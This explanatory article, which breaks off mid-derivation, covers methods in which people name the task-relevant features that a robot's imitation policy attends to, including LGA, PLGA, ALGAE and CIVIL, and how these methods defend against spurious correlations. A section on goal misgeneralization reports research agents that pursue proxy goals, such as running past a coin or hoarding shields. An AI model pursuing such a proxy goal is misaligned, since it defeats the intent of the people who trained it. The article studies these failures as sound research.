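# Human specification of task-relevant features as a defense against spurious generalization

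## Why can a policy learn the wrong feature from correct examples?

Human specification of task-relevant features is a family of machine learning methods. A person states which aspects of a situation matter for a task, and the learning system then ignores the rest or is penalized for reacting to them. The methods are a defence against spurious generalization, in which a system trained on correct examples learns to rely on something that merely accompanied the right behaviour, and fails when the two no longer occur together. Much of the work concerns robots that learn from a few examples.

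Such a robot runs on a policy, the learned rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. To train one, a person guides the robot arm through the task several times while the robot records its observations and the person's actions. These recordings are demonstrations. Behavioural cloning trains the policy to reproduce the recorded actions. In the version that Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, take as their starting point, training minimises the average of

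‖π(s) − a‖²

where s is a recorded state, a is the action the demonstrator took in it, and π(s) is the action the policy would take. The formula has no term for the demonstrator's reasons.

A feature is a describable aspect of a situation, such as the position of a cup or the colour of a light. It is task-relevant if the right action, or the value of an outcome, depends on it. The definition includes outcomes because some methods, instead of copying actions, learn a reward model, a function that scores situations by how well they meet a person's wishes.

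### The cup and the bowl

*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez et al., 2025), a paper on a method for teaching robots, describes a person teaching a robot arm to pick up a coffee cup. In every demonstration, a bowl happens to stand next to the cup. The robot could learn to reach for the cup or to go to the place beside the bowl, and either rule would reproduce every demonstration.

Suppose a robot must move its gripper to a cup on a counter, and in every demonstration a bowl stands directly behind the cup, nearer the wall. Measured from left to right along the counter, the cup's position c and the bowl's position b are then always equal. The right action is u = c. If the policy is a weighted sum of the two positions, u = w₁c + w₂b, its output during training is (w₁ + w₂)c, which is right whenever the weights sum to 1. If the cup is later at 2 and the bowl at 5, such a policy is right only when w₂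 = 0.

| Weights on cup and bowl | Output in training, c = b = 4 | Output at test, c = 2, b = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | 2, at the cup |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 4 | 3.5, between the two |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 5, at the bowl |

The tidying is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those the policy meets in use. The equality of b and c is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the right action that holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. Gradient descent, the standard fitting method, adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. If both weights start at zero, each step changes them by the same amount, because the two inputs are always equal in training. It stops at the weights in the middle row, (0.5, 0.5), which make the gripper close on air after the tidying.

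Dai and colleagues give the general form. Suppose the rows of a matrix X are the observations, a matrix U contains the actions, and W⋆ contains the weights the human uses, so that XW⋆ = U. If XV = 0, then X(W⋆ + V) = U, so the weights W⋆ + V also fit the demonstrations perfectly. The set of all such V is the null space of the training data. In this example, every row of X has the form (c, c), and the null space consists of the changes t(−1, 1), which shift an amount t of weight from the cup to the bowl. On the test row (2, 5), that change adds 3t to the output, so the gripper misses the cup by 1.5 when t = 0.5 and by 3 when t = 1.

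A thousand more demonstrations with the bowl beside the cup add a thousand more rows of the form (c, c). Each row gives zero when multiplied by (−1, 1), so neither adding such rows nor reweighting them narrows the choice of weights. One demonstration with the cup at 3, the bowl at 1 and the gripper going to 3 would be enough, because the weights must then satisfy both 3w₁ + w₂ = 3 and w₁ + w₂ = 1, and the only solution is (1, 0). The teacher therefore needs varied demonstrations, but enough variety is hard to get when the input is a camera image. An image contains many thousands of pixel values, and in the linear model any set of recorded moments smaller than that number leaves a null space.

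Testing on examples held back from training, the usual check in machine learning, does not expose the fault, because the bowl stands beside the cup in those examples too. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) reproduces a case from an earlier driving study. A policy with access to the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than one without (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it had nearly twice as many collisions in simulated driving (6.49 against 3.38).

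### What a person adds, and what a person can break

If the teacher says that the bowl does not matter, that statement can be turned into a mask, which marks each feature as relevant or irrelevant. A hard mask deletes the irrelevant features, while a soft mask penalises the model for reacting to them. With b deleted, the policy is u = w₁c. The same demonstrations now leave w₁ = 1 as the only solution, so no extra demonstration with the bowl moved is needed, and the gripper goes to 2 at test.

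If the teacher instead wants the robot to set down a sugar jar midway between the cup and the bowl, the right action is u = (c + b)/2. In training b = c, so the recorded numbers are identical to those for the first task. If somebody deletes b, training again gives u = c with no error, but in the tidied kitchen the jar lands at 2 instead of 3.5. Nobody can tell from the recordings whether deleting the bowl will fix the policy or break it, so the outcome depends entirely on whether the teacher's statement is right.

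The damage shows up in training only if the demonstrations vary the deleted feature. Suppose the cup is at 2 in two demonstrations, but the bowl is at 5 in the first and at 1 in the second. The jar should go at 3.5 in the first and 1.5 in the second. With the bowl's position b deleted, the policy receives the same input in both cases, so it minimizes squared error by predicting the average, 2.5, which is wrong both times.

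### When is it safe to hide part of the state?

Deleting a feature is one kind of state abstraction. *A Theory of State Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2019) defines a state abstraction as a function φ that maps each true state to an abstract state, typically with far fewer abstract states than true ones. Deleting the bowl is the function φ(c, b) = c, which merges all states that differ only in the bowl's position.

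For a policy that copies actions, an abstraction is safe when it never merges two states that call for different actions. In symbols, with π⋆ for the right policy,

φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) implies π⋆(s₁) = π⋆(s₂).

The feature φ(c, b) = c works for fetching the cup because (2, 5) and (2, 1) both require action 2. It fails for placing the jar because the same two inputs require different actions.

It matters a great deal which states the condition covers. If it covers only the training states, deleting the cup is as safe as deleting the bowl, because either number can replace the other. *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) notes the general problem that when a state contains two copies of a variable that always matters, each copy is irrelevant as long as the other remains, but the pair is not. Choosing between the copies requires knowing how they will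 behave in situations outside the data, and a person who knows what cups are for knows that.

Relevance can also change in the middle of a task. Andre and Russell (2002), in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe safe abstraction as ignoring what is irrelevant to the *current* decision. Jong and Stone's test case is a simulated taxi whose state includes the passenger's destination. The destination does not affect the best move until the passenger is inside the taxi, when it becomes essential. A single mask for the whole trip therefore has to keep it.

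The condition is not always enough for agents that learn from reward. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists it as the loosest of five conditions from earlier work and the only one that does not always preserve the best policy. In a toy problem from Jong and Stone, the agent starts with a choice of two actions. One earns nothing and leads to a state where the agent can collect 3. The other earns 1 and leads to a state where it can collect at most 1. The first route is better, with a total of 3 against 2. But the two later states share a best action, so the condition permits merging them. Once they are merged, both routes seem to lead to the same place, and the agent takes the immediate 1. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, reports that under this condition Q-learning, which estimates the total reward following each action, can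 settle on an inferior policy. Behavioural cloning does not estimate these totals and so avoids the problem, which means that a mask that is harmless for imitation may still harm reward learning.

A mask can have an omission error, which leaves out a feature the task needs, or an inclusion error, which keeps one it doesn't need. Peng and colleagues consider omission worse, because a policy will not succeed without a necessary feature, while surplus features make it learn less efficiently from the same data. Walsh and colleagues take a similar precaution in their algorithm, which carries abstractions from old problems to new ones and keeps a feature if it mattered in any of the old problems. But surplus features are only this harmless if the demonstrations vary them independently. If a surplus feature always varied with the necessary one, a policy that keeps it can fail as completely as one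 missing a necessary feature, for example by sending the gripper to the bowl instead of the cup.

### Distraction, causal confusion and goal misgeneralization

A robot may close its gripper on the wrong object because of any of three problems, which researchers often conflate.

Clutter can distract a policy even when the training data contains no misleading pattern. In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) define distractors as non-target objects that serve no purpose in the task. They placed such objects at random in simulated scenes, excluding any that would make the instruction ambiguous. The success rate of SpatialVLA, a policy that takes camera images and a verbal instruction, fell from 58.7% in the original scenes to 24.0%. Other policies' success rates fell less, and further training on cluttered scenes recovered only part of the loss. Newer systems also struggle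 with clutter. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) found that success at picking up an object was less than half as high with five or more distractors around the target as with none nearby. Reaching for the wrong object accounted for almost all of the drop.

In the linear model, a vase that appears in no demonstration contributes a column of zeros to X, so training does not constrain its weight, which keeps its initial value. If the vase appears later, it changes the action arbitrarily. The bowl instead makes the policy move the gripper towards it, because training associated the correct action with the bowl.

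That second pattern is causal confusion, in which an imitator relies on features that accompanied the expert's actions but did not cause them. De Haan and colleagues regard it as a mistake about causes, and illustrate it with a driving policy that brakes when the dashboard's brake light is on. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, disagree that the mistake is causal. They argue that behavioural cloning finds the right policy if the learner observes every variable, the data are unlimited and the demonstrations cover all situations. They attribute the failures to limited data or too restricted a class of policies, and argue that the policy's own mistakes make the failures worse by carrying it into states the expert rarely visited.

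For the cup robot, the two diagnoses describe the same facts. The robot observes both positions, but however many demonstrations it gets, none shows the bowl apart from the cup. Spencer and colleagues' remedy uses a simulator to correct for the mismatch, but its guarantee requires the demonstrator to have visited, at least occasionally, every state the learner will reach, and this demonstrator never visited (2, 5). Somebody has to supply new information, and naming the relevant feature is a way to do so that takes little effort.

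The problem is harder when the demonstrator acted on something the robot does not record. Spencer and colleagues grant that this confusion would be truly causal and would persist even with unlimited data. Standard remedies for distribution shift do not fix it. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) explains that they change where training measures the imitation error, for instance by reweighting states, but do not change the relation between the expert's actions and what the imitator observes. A mask does not help either, because it only hides inputs and cannot add the missing one.

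Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) call the problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem" in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, because each known instance has needed its own fix. They add an instance from current robotics, in which a small module learns to correct a large, fixed policy by predicting the difference between a human operator's action and the policy's action. If the module receives the policy's action as an input, it can cancel that action, and Guo and colleagues prove that training then amounts to cloning the operator from scratch. They fix this by withholding the input, which is a hard mask chosen by the designer.

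*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "goal misgeneralization" for an agent that keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. For example, the paper's video-game agent runs past a coin to the spot where coins used to be. The paper contrasts this with a capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible. Goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy, which is a feature or goal that coincides with the intended one in training but separates from it later. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a training situation non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. Such situations, which include every demonstration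 with the bowl beside the cup, give no signal against the proxy.

The table of weights separates the two failures. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires that the system still be capable of the intended task and that its behaviour be consistent with some other goal, but not that it represent a goal internally. An output of 5 meets these conditions because the robot reaches competently for the bowl, whereas with an output of 3.5 it reaches nothing. Both policies are causally confused, but only the one that outputs 5 has anything like a wrong goal.

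An agent can also attend to all the right features and still pursue the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a grid world to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, the agent kept gathering shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Monsters, shields and apples all affect which action is right in that game, so a person would have had no irrelevant feature to remove.

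## How does a task description in words become a list of relevant features?

Writing a mask by hand is slow when a robot can encounter many kinds of object. VIMA, a simulated tabletop where a robot arm moves objects, has 29 types of object and 81 colours and textures. A person who wants the robot to fetch "something to drink water out of" would have to check every entry in both lists. Peng and colleagues introduced language-guided abstraction (LGA), in which a language model does this instead, and the person supplies one sentence and a few demonstrations.

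### From an instruction to a masked image

LGA has three steps. In textualization, image-recognition software lists the objects in the scene by name and position. In feature abstraction, a language model reads that list together with the instruction and keeps the entries that matter for the task. In instantiation, the software draws the shortened list as an image in which every pixel of a relevant object is 1 and every other pixel is 0. The policy then trains on these images by minimising the average of

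‖π(f(s, ℓ)) − a‖²

where ℓ is the instruction and f stands for the three steps together. This is the behavioural-cloning formula with f(s, ℓ) in place of s. The policy never receives the instruction itself, so anything the sentence contributes has to pass through the mask.

Suppose the instruction is "bring me a fruit" and the table holds an orange, a brush and a drill. Textualization produces the three objects' names and pixel positions. The language model keeps the orange, and instantiation draws a black image with a white patch where the orange lies. From the demonstration, the policy learns where to grip the object that the white patch marks, how fast to move and where to take it. If the table later holds an apple, the language model keeps the apple and the policy again receives a white patch, so the policy doesn't need a concept of fruit.

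In the simulated experiments, the researchers asked a language model, GPT-4, about one object type or colour at a time, such as whether the target object could be a bowl or whether it could be striped. With 29 types and 81 colours, each instruction takes 110 yes-or-no questions. The mask allows any accepted type to combine with any accepted colour, so it cannot specify which colours go with which types. For example, if an instruction to fetch ripe fruit yielded tomato and banana as types and red and yellow as colours, the mask would also accept a yellow tomato.

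### Thirteen tasks and eighteen participants

Peng and colleagues tested LGA on 13 scenarios in VIMA. In nine, the robot arm picked up an object and placed it on a pallet. In two it rotated an object, and in two it swept a block without touching something else. The objects specified in the instructions ranged from a "red heart" to a consonant with a warm colour on it. A program generated 10 to 50 demonstrations per scenario, and the researchers tested each trained policy on 20 scenes.

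For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary cloning policies that received the instruction as a numerical code. One version was also trained on extra demonstrations with random noise added, a standard way to make cloning more robust. Another also received the simulator's outlines of the objects. For the human comparison, eighteen people from around MIT completed two conditions. In one they typed the relevant types and colours into a file themselves, and in the other they corrected a file that GPT-4 had already filled in. Half started with the first condition and half with the second.

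Policies built on any of the feature lists succeeded more often than the cloning policies at every number of demonstrations. GPT-4's uncorrected lists worked about as well as the corrected ones, and both LGA versions took significantly less of people's time than typing the lists (p < 0.001 on every task). The cloning policy with object outlines also did worse, so good outlines alone do not explain the gain. The averages across scenarios are stronger evidence than the result for any single scenario, because a success rate of 70% measured on 20 test scenes has a standard error of about ten percentage points.

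Two further experiments, each with 50 demonstrations and 20 test scenes, changed the conditions between training and test. LGA beat the noise-trained cloning policy in both.

One of them changed the instructions. Each training scene contained a single candidate, such as a tomato or an apple, and the instruction named it. Test scenes contained both, and the instruction was either a familiar one or "Bring me a fruit", which had not occurred in training. This is close to the problem of the cup and the bowl. A cloning policy can ignore the instruction without making an error when the only candidate is always the right one, but it then fails when it needs the instruction to choose between two. Given "bring me a tomato", LGA erases the apple, so the policy's input again contains one object.

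The other experiment changed the scenes, and it is a weaker test. In training, for example, the target might be only red or blue, while at test it was pink or had an extra object beside it. Neither change was designed to put the old colour on a wrong object, which would be equivalent to moving the bowl to the far end of the counter. So the experiment shows that LGA copes with unfamiliar scenes, but provides less evidence about misleading ones.

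A variant of LGA that received the full image alongside the mask held up as well. In these tasks, then, the policy did not need the rest of the scene deleted, as long as something pointed it to the right object. (The paper's appendix describes even the standard LGA network as taking both images, which conflicts with the main text.)

The researchers also tried LGA on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. They recorded one demonstration of bringing a fruit and one of throwing away a drink, then changed the scene, for instance by replacing the soda can with a water bottle and adding distractors. They report that the robot completed both tasks "consistently" but don't give the number of trials. Failures usually happened because the software outlined an object but did not label it.

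### Errors in the lists

That kind of failure could not occur in VIMA, because the simulator supplied a correct outline and name for every object. The simulated results therefore measure how well a language model chooses from a complete and correct list of objects.

They also mix two effects. Each feature list determined the mask. It also determined the training scenes, because the researchers drew the target objects for the demonstrations from it. If a list leaves out the letter T, there are no demonstrations with a T, and the mask erases any T on the table at test time. A better list improves both the examples and the masks, and we cannot tell from the main comparison how much each contributed.

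The paper's first three authors wrote the "true" lists from which the test scenes came, and these lists contain mistakes. Their list for the consonant with a warm colour has G, M, R and V but omits T, which is one of VIMA's letters and is on GPT-4's list. No test scene for that task contained a T, so whether a participant or GPT-4 listed it made no difference to their success rates. The printed list for rotating something to drink from allows only four red textures, the same four as for the red heart, though the instruction mentions no colour. If the authors and the participants left out the same feature, the omission would not have affected the success rates.

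GPT-4 made mistakes of its own. For a vowel with multiple colours, it wrongly listed plain yellow, dark yellow and dark green, and left out several patterns that the authors counted, such as the red swirl. For the warm-coloured consonant, it accepted dark red and green stripes but not red and green stripes. GPT-4 answered 110 separate questions, which makes such inconsistencies possible.

One instruction in the user study asked for a letter or, if there were several, the one earliest in the alphabet. GPT-4 listed every letter except V as relevant. This was an omission error, because V is the right answer when it is the only letter on the table. Even a complete list would not determine which letter to choose, because that depends on which other letters are present. E, for example, is wrong if there is also an A. The mask can therefore only keep all the letters, and the policy must learn alphabetical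 order from their shapes.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that LGA assumes software can segment each relevant feature (outline it in the image) and words can express it well enough for a person or a language model to judge its relevance. LGA also assumes that single scenes contain everything that matters. Relative position fits these assumptions poorly, and properties such as how full or slippery a cup is have no outline to segment.

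### Preferences that nobody mentioned

People also leave things out of their instructions. Someone who says "throw away the can" may want the robot to keep clear of electronics on the way, but LGA would erase the drill on the floor as irrelevant. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) presents PLGA, a method that tries to recover such preferences from the demonstrations. PLGA looks for pairs of demonstrations whose starting scenes have identical LGA masks but whose movements differ by more than a set distance. Such a pair violates the condition for a safe abstraction, because the mask has merged two states that require different actions.

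When PLGA finds a pair, it prompts GPT-4 for an explanation. The prompt lists what the two scenes have in common and what appears in only one of them, and states that the person moved differently, but not how. GPT-4 returns a few possible preferences with confidence scores that add up to 1. PLGA computes the entropy of the scores, which measures how evenly they are spread. With natural logarithms, scores of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.64, which is under the threshold of 1, so PLGA adopts the top answer. Four equal scores have an entropy of 1.39, so PLGA gets the answer from the person instead. A further query requests the features that matter given the preference. If the preference is to avoid electronics, the new mask keeps laptops too, even if no demonstration contained one.

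The procedure can detect the preference only if two of the recorded demonstrations conflict. If no drill ever lay on the floor while the person was demonstrating, there is no such conflict and the preference goes undetected.

The simulated tests covered nine preferences that most people would share, such as picking a ripe tomato or sweeping food around a stove when it is hot. Each preference had 20 demonstrations, ten with the decisive feature in the scene and ten without. PLGA tended to do better than LGA and ordinary cloning, but the difference was statistically significant in only four of the nine cases, which is not surprising with five test scenes per policy.

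For personal preferences, such as a favourite food, the researchers recruited 12 participants. GPT-4's scores had higher entropy on these tasks (p = 0.005), which suggests that entropy can indicate when to ask the user. But the researchers chose the entropy threshold of 1 after seeing these results, so its accuracy on new tasks is unknown. Participants found stating a preference in a sentence much less effortful and frustrating than editing a feature list, and they rated the resulting performance about the same. Policies that used the stated preferences also outperformed LGA's. However, the researchers judged correctness against the feature list that each participant had compiled by hand in the other condition, so any feature a participant forgot to list counted as irrelevant.

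The demonstrator walked the Spot robot over a shirt on the ground and around a drill. The robot later avoided a laptop, which had not appeared in training. Most failures again came from objects the software could not name.

### Adding features until the demonstrations make sense

A single demonstration can reveal a gap too, if there is something to compare it with. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, compare it with what the robot would have done. Their method, ALGAE, learns a reward model instead of copying actions. The reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = θ·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the feature values in state s and θ their weights. ALGAE starts with a short list of features and repeats a loop:

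1. Fit the weights to the demonstrations. The fitting method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that a person chooses a path τ with probability proportional to exp(θ·φ(τ)), where φ(τ) is the sum of the feature values along the path.
2. Compute the path that earns the most under these weights.
3. Stop if this path is close enough to the demonstration.
4. Otherwise, show both paths to a language model (GPT-4o), ask for one new feature that explains what the demonstration did better, and ask for code to compute it. Add the feature and start again.

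For example, a robot that has learned only to approach a plant may hold the watering can at the wrong height. Comparing this behavior with the demonstration can lead the language model to propose the can's height above the pot as a relevant feature.

The simulated tests used small grid worlds and a robot arm carrying a coffee cup. In each, the true reward depended on a feature missing from the initial list. The table gives scores for test scenes with a new goal location, from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best.

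| Missing feature | ALGAE | Language model alone | Raw state | Random path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to a stove (grid) | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Distance to a laptop (arm) | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Tilt of the cup (arm) | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Distance to a person (arm) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

"Language model alone" means that the model proposed all the features and their weights from the task description. "Raw state" means fitting the reward directly to the numbers describing the scene, which worked no better than choosing paths at random. In the last row, the language model alone did as well as ALGAE, although the paper states that ALGAE beat the alternatives on every feature. The two also tied on that feature, at 0.53, when the object moved instead of the goal.

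When two features were missing, such as the laptop's position and the cup's tilt, the score rose with each pass through the loop. On the Spot robot, with three demonstrations per task, ALGAE outperformed the language model alone by a wider margin than in simulation. The room was cluttered, and the language model alone wrote rewards that depended on the robot's position relative to every object in the room.

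The experiments made step 3 easier for ALGAE than it would be in practice. Peng and colleagues used the true features to measure how close the two paths were, and a real user's robot would not have those features. This gave ALGAE a reliable signal that something was still missing, while the language model alone got a single attempt. The prompts also helped. The one for the robot arm lists only two objects in the scene, a person and a laptop, which leaves few candidates when the missing feature is the distance to one of them. The researchers suggest that a human could judge how close the paths are instead, and they acknowledge that ALGAE works only if the language model's priors match what the user wants.

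Another limit of the loop is that ALGAE can detect a missing feature only when its existing features fail to reproduce the demonstrations, so it misses a feature that already has a good proxy among them. Suppose ALGAE starts with one feature, the gripper's distance to the bowl, and the bowl stands beside the cup in every demonstration. The best path under a reward based on that feature ends where the demonstrations end, so the loop stops at step 3 without a question about the cup.

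Later reward-learning methods use language models in other ways. In Masked IRL, a language model marks the irrelevant features, and the method then penalises the reward function for responding to them. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have language models write the entire reward function as code, and an evolutionary search revises the code until it fits expert demonstrations. They report accurate rewards in simulated control tasks and in a test environment for phone apps. A person can read the code to see which features it uses.

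### Masks for ordinary camera images

Since the LGA experiments, several groups have built masks without a simulator's labels. In *PEEK*, Zhang, Memmel and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to mark the relevant points in a robot's camera image. The mask blacks out everything outside small squares around those points. In simulated cube stacking, the masks raised a policy's success rate from 33.5% to 65.6%, and drawing a suggested path for the gripper on the image raised it to 73.6%. On a real robot arm, masks and paths together multiplied the overall success of two policies by 2.5 and 3.4. An earlier method that relied on a standard object detector gave those two policies no overall improvement. The detector often picked the wrong objects in clutter and almost always missed the gripper, so the perfect labels in the early simulations were evidently a large advantage.

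PEEK's training labels systematically omit stationary objects that the robot avoids. To produce the labels at scale, Zhang and colleagues tracked points through recordings of robots at work and discarded every point that moved by less than 5% of the image's size, assuming it was unlikely to matter. The labels also cover the places where moved objects end up, so a plate that receives a carrot stays visible. But a laptop that the robot carefully avoids does not move, so it is labelled irrelevant in every such recording, even though no person judged it unimportant.

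In *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation*, Song, Kodagoda and colleagues (2026) take the list of relevant objects directly from the instruction. For "put spoon on towel", their software keeps the spoon, the towel and the robot, and paints background over forks, spatulas and other likely clutter. The robot policy needs no retraining. With 18 look-alike objects on the table, the success rate of π₀, a large pretrained robot policy, rose from 43.0% to 77.5%. When the software filled the erased areas with a flat average colour instead of background, the rate reached only 56.5%. Flat patches seem to disrupt a policy that learned from ordinary images, a problem LGA avoids by training on masked images from the start.

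In a second task, putting a carrot on a plate, masking consistently lowered success. Song and colleagues suggest that a moderately cluttered table resembles the scenes in the policy's training data and helps the policy orient itself, and that the painting sometimes distorts the scene. If they are right, an object that is irrelevant to the task can still be useful to a particular policy, and no task description would reveal that.

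The relevant features can also change during a task. Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters, When?*, trained a policy to pick up an object and put it in a container. When they added three other objects of the target's colour, the policy picked the right one only 39.2% of the time, though once it had the right object, it nearly always placed it successfully. Adding two containers of the same shape as the target container barely affected picking but cut successful placement to 33.9%. So the object matters first and the container only later, like the destination in the taxi problem. LGA's single list would include both for the whole task.

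Chavan and colleagues' modified policy predicts which phase of the task it is in and receives a picture of the object or container that matters then. With competing objects and containers on the table, success in their harder task rose from 14.0% to 88.5%. Pasting images of competing objects into the training pictures, without specifying the target at test, achieved 64.0% in that task and did slightly better than the modified policy in the easier one (100.0% against 94.5%). Where varied training images are this easy to make, they can replace much of the specification. A wrong specification does harm. In a separate test with cups, giving the policy a picture of a distractor instead of the target raised its choice of the distractor from at most 1% to between 35% and 91%.

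All these systems use the list of features largely unchanged. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) tests the list by measuring how well an agent performs with it. The agents are language models that carry out household and science tasks in text-based simulations, normally by rereading everything that has happened so far. A second language model writes a short program that decides what the agent keeps in its notes, such as which cupboards it has searched and what it is holding. A program passes if the agent retains at least 90% of its original success rate and reads less text than with a naive set of notes. The first program passed in only 2 of 10 families of tasks. The later gains came from a search in which the second model compared failed runs with the original agent's runs and revised the program.

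The finished programs cut the text the agent read by up to 71%, with no detectable loss of success on average. Hiding parts of the notes significantly reduced success for seven of the eight groups of entries, by up to 36.1 percentage points, which confirmed that most of them mattered. The search could find these features because the simulations provide feedback on whether each task succeeded, but a robot that passes too close to someone's laptop gets no such feedback unless the person gives it.

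## How can people show what matters while they teach?

LGA's language model works from one sentence and a list of objects, so it must infer what the teacher had in mind. A teacher who is present can supply more information by marking and naming objects while demonstrating. An eye tracker can also record where the teacher looks, and a user can answer questions after the robot has failed.

### Markers and speech

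In CIVIL, the method that Dai and colleagues built for problems like the cup and the bowl, the teacher first sticks small printed markers on the objects that matter, such as the cup and the coffee machine. Each marker has a black-and-white pattern that lets the robot calculate the marker's position and orientation from its camera image. While demonstrating, the teacher also tells the robot what to look at, such as the light on the coffee machine. Speech can add information that a marker's position can't, such as whether the light is on.

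A segmentation program draws a box around each object that the teacher names or marks, and CIVIL sets every pixel outside the boxes to zero. After the demonstrations, the teacher removes the markers and software paints them out of the recorded images, so the policy cannot learn to rely on them.

Training has two phases. In the first, a neural network called the encoder, f, converts the masked image y′ and the arm's own state x into a short list of features, and a policy converts the features into an action. Some of the features are explicit, meaning that CIVIL trains them to equal the recorded marker positions and orientations. The others are implicit. They have no target of their own, and they come to hold whatever else inside the boxes helps to predict the teacher's actions. The training loss is a sum,

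L = L_policy + L_explicit

where the first term grows as the predicted actions depart from the teacher's, and the second as the explicit features depart from the marker readings.

A robot working alone has no markers and nobody talking to it, so it has no masked images either. The second phase therefore freezes the encoder and trains another network, c, on the full image y. It minimises the sum of

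‖f(x, y′) − c(x, y)‖²

so that c learns to compute from the cluttered image the features that f computes from the masked one. Afterwards the robot needs only c and the policy. LGA, by contrast, has to build a new mask in every scene.

The second phase can bring back the null space that the mask removed in the first, because the network c receives the whole image, including the bowl. If the bowl stands beside the cup in every demonstration, c can match the target features just as well by locating the bowl. Play data can remove the null space again. It consists of images of other arrangements of the scene, with the relevant objects boxed and their positions recorded, but without demonstrated actions. When the cup and the bowl stand apart in an image, the loss penalizes c for locating the bowl, and nobody has to guide the arm to produce such an image. Dai and colleagues describe play data as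 optional, but without it the loss does not discourage c from relying on the bowl.

Play data also affects how the results should be interpreted. In a simulated picking task, the robot had to lift a red block from a cluttered table. The block was always on the left or right side in the demonstrations, but could be anywhere in the tests. With 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always succeeded when the block was in the middle. The five other methods, including plain behavioural cloning, each succeeded less than 20% of the time there, although they succeeded more than 50% of the time at the sides. But CIVIL also received as many play scenes as demonstrations, with objects arranged randomly and the block's position labelled. The network that locates the block had therefore probably been trained on scenes with the block in the middle, even though the policy had not. Only one of the other methods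 used the play images, and it did not receive the labels.

In a second simulated task, a light bulb indicates whether to open a drawer or slide a door. CIVIL had no play data for this task but still had the highest success rate, though plain cloning did surprisingly well. Dai and colleagues report that CIVIL's results differed significantly from those of the other four methods but not from cloning's. The drawer and door were always in the same place, which also made the task easier, so comparing the two tasks cannot isolate the effect of the play data.

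The experiments on a real arm come closer to the cup and the bowl. Each of the four tasks had a distractor that accompanied the target in training and not in the tests:

- In the demonstrations of pressing a red button, a yellow cup always stood behind the button.
- When the robot learned to pick up a cup, a bowl was always in front of it.
- In a cooking task, a tomato can was on the table whenever the pan held vegetables to stir, and a sauce bottle whenever it held meat to scoop.
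- The bowl that the robot had to pull to the middle of the table always contained a plastic eggplant and stood behind a carrot.

An expert gave 10 demonstrations for the button task and 20 for each of the others. CIVIL succeeded more often than both of its competitors in every task. One competitor, Task-VIOLA, had a success rate below 15% throughout, even though a person had chosen the relevant objects for it too. Dai and colleagues suggest that this happened because Task-VIOLA combines those objects with features of the whole image, which lets the distractors back in, and because it must find the objects again as the robot moves, which often failed once the gripper touched them.

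The researchers tested whether ordinary users could do this by recruiting ten students, eight of whom had interacted with robots before. Each student had five minutes to teach the arm to put a cup under a coffee machine by demonstration alone, and another five minutes in which they added markers and speech. The second session's time limit included placing markers and collecting any play data. The students gave about eleven demonstrations in the first condition and nine in the second. The policies trained with CIVIL succeeded in more than 77% of tests, compared with about 40% for cloning. The students also found the markers and speech intuitive.

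The researchers pooled everyone's data, so the success rates do not describe individual users. From the pool they drew 13 demonstrations for CIVIL and 15 for cloning, about seven minutes of data each. They tested each method in nine scenes with three training runs, so the rates amount to roughly 21 successes in 27 attempts for CIVIL and 11 for cloning. The clutter was placed at random, so the study did not include a misleading companion object. Much of the gain came from precision. The cup always started in the same position, yet the cloning policy failed to pick it up in 48% of the tests, compared with 15% for CIVIL. The study is good evidence that a few minutes spent on markers can help more than two extra demonstrations, but the evidence on spurious correlations comes from the expert's four tasks.

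Speech was also easier to interpret than it would be in a home, because the software matched each phrase to a prepared list describing every object on the table. For example, it matched "black Keurig" to "black coffee maker". The teacher also has to remember every object that matters, because CIVIL blacks out any object the teacher neither marks nor mentions.

### How much data does each extra feature cost?

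Dai and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for keeping the list of features short, but their derivation does not support it. They claim that the data needed to learn a linear policy grows exponentially with the number of features, d, which would mean that removing a few irrelevant features greatly reduces the teaching required.

They consider ordinary least squares, which chooses the weights with the smallest squared error on N recorded samples. If the features are independent and equally variable, each estimated weight has a variance of about r/N, where r is the variance of the noise in the teacher's actions divided by the variance of a feature. They measure the overall uncertainty by the entropy of all the weights together, which is

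h = (d/2) · ln(2πe · r/N).

From this they conclude that uncertainty rises linearly with d and falls only logarithmically with N, so that each added feature multiplies the data needed. But d also multiplies the logarithm, so additional samples lower the entropy faster when there are more features. Solving for N at a fixed entropy gives

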